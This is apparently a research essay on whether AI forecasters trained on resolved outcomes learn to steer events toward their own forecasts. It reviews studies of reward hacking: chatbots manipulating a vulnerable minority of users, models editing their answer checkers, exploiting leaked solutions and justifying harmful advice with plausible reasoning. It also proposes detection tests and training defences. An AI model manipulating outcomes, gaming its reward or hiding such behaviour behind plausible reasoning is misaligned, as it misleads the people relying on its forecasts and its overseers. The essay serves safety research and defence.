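Their second approach removes the incentive from the score. The expected Brier score is the sum of (p − f)² and f(1 − f), and all the reward for steering comes from making f(1 − f) smaller. So they propose scoring only (p − f)², which is zero for every self-consistent forecast. In the bank example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all score equally well, so the model would have no reward-based reason to prefer a near-certain run to an uncertain one.

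The difficulty is that f is unknown. With n outcomes that share the same probability after the forecast, a developer can estimate the penalty without bias:

estimated penalty = (q − p)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

Here q is the fraction of the n outcomes in which the event happened. If the forecast is 0.7 and the event happens in 8 of 10 cases, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.018, or about −0.008. A squared error can't be negative, but the estimates are correct on average, which is enough for the incentive.

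With a single outcome, the formula divides by zero, so it can't be used for most of the questions in the training sets described earlier. An election or a bank run on a given date happens only once. A developer could pool questions that received the same forecast, but the reward would then mostly measure calibration across the group. A model that gave every question the same average probability could score well without using any information specific to each one.

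## Can a small share still teach a model to steer?

A small share of influenceable questions can probably teach a model to steer if training rewards steering and the model can recognise the questions where steering works. The best evidence is an experiment in which chatbots learned to manipulate a vulnerable 2% of simulated users while treating the rest normally. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a forecaster. In some other experiments, models stopped using a rare exploit or never found it.

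### Chatbots that targeted a vulnerable minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, to please users played by another language model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In their therapy setting, each user described a problem such as gambling or an urge to steal. Only vulnerable users gave the chatbot high ratings for encouraging the behavior. The chatbot also saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of vulnerable users mentioned traits such as gullibility.

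In each round of training, the chatbot talked to a new batch of users, who rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the model to produce more responses like those in the thumbs-up conversations and fewer like those in the thumbs-down ones.

When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving appropriate advice to the vast majority. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

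Gullibility is an obvious clue, so Williams and colleagues tried others, with half of the users vulnerable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned from the gullibility notes. In another version, the opening messages were identical, and the chatbot had to identify vulnerable users during the conversation. It made more mistakes in telling the two groups apart, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with everyone else.

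The colour experiment shows that a model can target a group without being given any clue about why the group is exploitable. A forecaster could likewise learn that extreme forecasts score well on questions containing the word "depositors", without reasoning about how depositors respond to forecasts.

### Why 2% may be harder for a forecaster

The vulnerable users probably accounted for much more than 2% of the training signal. Only the top 6.25% of conversations became positive examples, so if all the vulnerable users' conversations were included, they would make up about a third of those examples. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar gap in a real training run on a mixture of tasks. The model exploited leaked solutions in 12% of its attempts at one group of coding tasks, but in 43% of the attempts that earned a positive reward.

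Most forecasting systems don't select their training examples this way. Their rewards are also noisier, because each question has a single yes/no outcome, whereas the simulated users' ratings were averages over the ratings the model might have given. In the earlier example with an honest forecast of 0.70 and a response slope of 0.5, publishing 1.0 improves the expected Brier score by 0.06. But individual scores vary so much that telling the two forecasts apart would take about 350 published questions for each, by the same statistical standard as the earlier publication experiment. A set of 10,000 questions with a 2% share contains only 200 influenceable questions.

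Training can add up many weak signals even if they wouldn't pass a significance test, so this doesn't rule out learning to steer from 200 questions, but it does suggest that a forecaster would learn more slowly than the chatbot did.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) later reported experiments with people in the US, the UK and India, but it measures how models affect people, not what a model can learn from a vulnerable minority. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) is more relevant because it studied training. It found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model repeat false information to everyone. That would be easier to notice than behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

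### An early experiment on prediction

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a very simple prediction task. A learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner could therefore accept a worse score now to get a better one later.

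Ordinary gradient training almost never taught the learners to steer. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to predict more than 0.5, even though the scoring had not changed. A developer who keeps whichever forecaster has the best live scores applies a weaker form of the same selection.

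Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by rotating the learners between copies of the task, so that each sacrifice benefited a different learner. Rotation didn't work in their simulated news recommender, where learners could change what readers liked. It would probably do little for forecasting either, because a forecast that influences its own question improves its own score before the learners rotate.

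In the recommender experiment, population-based training increased how much learners changed readers, but only for learners with accuracy above 60%. So if a weak forecaster doesn't steer, that is only limited evidence that a stronger one won't. We can't draw conclusions about small shares from this experiment, because every step of the prediction task offered the same opportunity to influence readers, and the learner had no text to help it recognise that opportunity.

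### When an exploit rarely works

In arithmetic and coding tasks, researchers can control more precisely how often cheating is rewarded. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems had the same wrong answer, from one to all 64.

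Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, and 16% when it accepted the same wrong answer on all of them. The rate fell in the first case because the problems shared the model's parameters. Each time the checker rejected a wrong answer on one problem, training made that answer less likely on the others too, including any where the checker would have accepted it. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the difference between the two cases disappeared.

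In forecasting, the corresponding habit would be publishing 1.0 when the honest forecast is 0.70. Insulated questions penalize that habit, so if they make up 98% of the set, they will tend to suppress it on all questions unless the model learns to treat the other 2% differently. The earlier calculation for a model that couldn't tell the two types apart gave the same result.

In the arithmetic experiment, all ten training runs at the two highest learning rates amplified the rare exploit instead of suppressing it. The 16% average is high largely because one run collapsed; the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. Every problem had an exploit throughout, so the experiment varied how many problems one exploit worked on, not how many were exploitable.

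In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) varied how much cheating a model saw before reinforcement learning began. The models solved number puzzles and could edit the program that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated.

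Developers might fine-tune a forecaster on a stronger model's reasoning before training it on outcomes. If the stronger model chose a forecast in a few of those examples for the effect it would have on the outcome, those examples could matter more than the share of influenceable questions. An auditor who labelled only the questions would miss them.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that cheating can also be hard to elicit. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models on exploitable coding tasks and tried many settings, including different mixes of exploits. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits.

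Steering may be easier to discover than a coding exploit. To cheat on a coding task, a model usually has to do something specific and unlikely, such as rewriting a test. A forecaster's forecasts already vary between rollouts, say from 0.68 to 0.74, so training can favour the higher numbers and move the forecast up a little at a time. But the forecaster's reward is much noisier than the coding model's, and it's unclear which difference matters more.

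### Could replay alone teach steering?

Replay training doesn't reward steering, but a replay-trained model might still begin to steer after deployment. Suppose one model learns to report the event's probability, and another learns to report whichever number it predicts will score best. On resolved questions, both give the same forecasts and receive the same rewards, so training doesn't select for one over the other. They would differ only after deployment, when their inputs indicate that people will read and respond to their forecasts. The second model might then steer to improve its score.

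The obvious reason to doubt that a small share can teach a model to steer is that replay doesn't reward the extra work. To steer, a model has to recognize that its forecast will be public, estimate how people will respond, and choose a number accordingly. Replay gives it no practice at this, and it can earn the full reward by estimating probabilities in the ordinary way.

That reply gives a reason to think steering is less likely, but it doesn't show that replay teaches honesty in cases where honesty would lower the score. Language models can also pick up the idea of steering from their pretraining text, which contains plenty about self-fulfilling prophecies, and from instructions to maximize their score in some forecasting prompts, like the one mentioned earlier.

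There is little direct evidence for either side. Exploits can spread beyond the tasks on which models learned them. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained to nudge users towards harmful choices also lied about failed bookings, a setting it had not trained on. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a 2025 result from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways. In both cases, though, training had first rewarded an exploit. These results make it plausible that steering learned on one kind of live question could spread to another, but training on replay rewards no steering that could spread.

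In the EleutherAI result, models mostly didn't use exploits until prompted to. A replay-trained forecaster might likewise behave honestly by default but steer when told that its forecast will be public and that it should maximize its score. This suggests testing forecasters with such a prompt first.

### Asking the same question twice

A tester can look for steering without waiting for outcomes. The tester pairs each influenceable question with an insulated one that has a similar honest forecast, deadline and amount of evidence. The model then answers every question twice, in separate sessions. In one session, the tester tells the model that a widely read website will publish the forecast immediately, and in the other, that the forecast will stay sealed until the question resolves.

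On a self-fulfilling question, a steering model should move towards 0 or 1 when it expects publication. On an insulated question, it has no reason to move. The tester can measure each forecast's distance from 0.5, so that moves towards 0 and moves towards 1 don't cancel out. Suppose 200 pairs give these averages:

| Question type | Distance from 0.5 when sealed | Distance from 0.5 when published | Shift |
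|---|---|---|---|
| Influenceable | 0.20 | 0.29 | +0.09 |
| Insulated | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 |

The shift of 0.02 on insulated questions can't be steering. Perhaps the model gives bolder answers when its audience is larger. Subtracting this shift from the one on influenceable questions leaves 0.07. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the pairs, its 95% margin of error is about 0.035, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

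The tester should run the same test on the model from before forecasting training, since a shift that already appears in that version didn't come from the rewards. Self-defeating questions need a separate analysis because steering on them can move a forecast towards 0.5.

### What else could move the forecast

An honest model should also sometimes change its forecast when that forecast will be published, because publication can change the event's probability. Suppose the response function is again f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p, and that without a published forecast people act as though the event has a 50% chance. Its actual probability is then 60%, so the right sealed forecast is 0.60. The right published forecast is the self-consistent one, 0.70, because publishing it makes the probability 70%. An honest model therefore moves its forecast 10 points towards 1, which would look like steering in the test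 above.

The tester can separate the two by choosing cases where they point in opposite directions. If no forecast is published and people act as though the event has a 90% chance, its probability is 80%. Publishing an honest forecast calms them a little.

| | People would otherwise assume 50% | People would otherwise assume 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sealed forecast | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Honest published forecast | 0.70 | 0.70 |
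| Best-scoring published forecast | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the right-hand column, publication lowers an honest model's forecast and raises a steering model's. For real questions, nobody knows people's response to a forecast this precisely, so the tester would have to invent questions and describe the response in the prompt. A model might behave differently on invented questions, which is a reason to run both versions of the test.

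A model might also try to influence events to protect people rather than to improve its score, for example by understating the chance of a bank run to avoid starting one. The tester can check for this by including welcome events, such as a charity appeal reaching its target, with honest forecasts both above and below 0.5. A protective model would lower its forecasts of bank runs and raise those of successful appeals, whereas a steering model would push both kinds of forecast towards whichever extreme gave the better score, even if that made a bank run more likely.

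Asking the model to explain its forecast may not help much. Williams and colleagues read their chatbot's private reasoning and found that it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A forecaster that had learned to publish a probability of 1.0 could similarly give a plausible argument from the evidence.

The test can also miss steering. If a developer published every forecast during training, the model never had to distinguish public forecasts from sealed ones. It might have learned to give extreme forecasts on anything that looks like a bank run, in which case it would give them in the sealed condition too, and the test would show no shift. To catch this, the tester could keep some forecasts on real influenceable questions sealed and compare them with the outcomes. If the model gives a 100% forecast for events that happen 70% of the time, it may have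 learned to steer, although overconfidence from other causes would look the same. A second model trained on the same questions by replay would help separate these explanations.

### Filtering and down-weighting

A developer who removed every question flagged by the classifier in the earlier example would still miss a fifth of the influenceable ones. Of the 8,800 questions left from the original 10,000, about 187, or 2.1%, would be influenceable. That is close to the fraction of vulnerable users that Williams and colleagues found sufficient.

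The questions that remain would be the ones that were hard for the classifier to recognise, and they might be hard for the forecaster too. But training might teach the forecaster to pick up clues that the classifier missed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes toy tasks in which penalties on detectable cheating fail to suppress undetectable cheating. The tasks were tuned to produce that result, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

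Such defences have had mixed results in other experiments. Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports better results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The best interventions roughly matched the performance of training without the loophole.

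Unlike a filter on conversations, a filter on forecasting questions acts before the model answers, so the model can't learn to write answers that get past it.

But the filter removes many of the questions people most want answered. Politics and economics make up about 72% of the questions that Dai and colleagues collected, so removing both subjects would leave little more than a quarter of the set. Filtering question by question is less wasteful, but in the classifier example, about 38% of the removed questions were insulated. A developer could instead remove only the questions with the steepest responses, which offer most of the possible gain. *SimHack* (2026) gives some support for this approach in other tasks. It predicts which training prompts contribute most to cheating, and intervening on those prompts delayed it.

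Filtering out influenceable questions also removes chances to practise honest forecasting. A model that has never trained on a leadership contest has not been rewarded for steering one, but it has not learned to forecast one honestly either, and it may still face such questions after deployment. In replay training, filtering removes useful practice without removing any reward for steering, because steering earns none.

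Down-weighting influenceable questions keeps some of the forecasting practice they provide, but it may not stop steering. Giving each one a tenth of its normal weight reduces the incentive to be honest and the incentive to steer equally. If the model recognises such a question, its best-scoring forecast stays the same, and the model learns to give that forecast more slowly. Down-weighting helps mainly when the model can't tell influenceable questions from others. A share of 10% would then have the effect of a share of about 1%.

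For live training, it seems better to keep the influenceable questions and seal the forecasts on them until the questions resolve. The model still learns from the outcomes, and the developer can publish forecasts on the insulated questions as usual. This depends on the same classifier, because forecasts on any influenceable questions it misses would still be published. The safest option is to seal every forecast made for training.

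### Training with and without influenceable questions

The most direct way to find out whether a small share matters is to train otherwise identical forecasters on different shares of influenceable questions and give each one the published-or-sealed test. Using real outcomes would be slow and sometimes unethical, so the first version should simulate how people respond to forecasts. The insulated questions could be real ones that have already resolved. For each influenceable question, a program would calculate the event's probability from the published forecast, then use that probability to draw an outcome at random.

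Simulation also gives the researchers labels they can trust, because they choose the response function themselves. Real forecasting questions allow no check like the one in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of 49 coding tasks, confirming that those tasks were exploitable.

The experiment needs three kinds of training run, all with the same total number of questions:

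| Training run | Influenceable share | What the forecast does |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1%, 2%, 10% or 50% | Changes the simulated outcome |
| Sealed | 1%, 2%, 10% or 50% | Has no effect |
| Filtered | 0% | Has no effect |

The runs should be large, because at a 1% share a set would need about 70,000 questions to include the 700 required to tell forecasts of 0.70 and 1.0 apart in the earlier calculation. The researchers should repeat each run from several random starting points, since single runs in the arithmetic experiment varied widely. They should also use a training algorithm that doesn't subtract the group's average reward, because that subtraction can cancel the reward for steering and make every share look safe. A second set of runs with the subtraction would show whether this happens in practice.

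The researchers would then test each model on kinds of questions it had not seen, such as leadership contests for a model trained on simulated bank runs. If the 2% model steers on bank runs about as strongly as the 50% model, then reducing the share will not prevent steering on questions a model can recognise. If the 2% model also steers on leadership contests, then removing only the kinds of questions where steering has already appeared would not be enough.

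Comparing the sealed and filtered models would show whether practice on influenceable questions makes a forecaster more honest. Neither model ever earns a reward for steering. If both steer when told that their forecasts will be public, and the starting model didn't, that would be the first direct evidence that training can lead a model to steer without rewarding it for steering.
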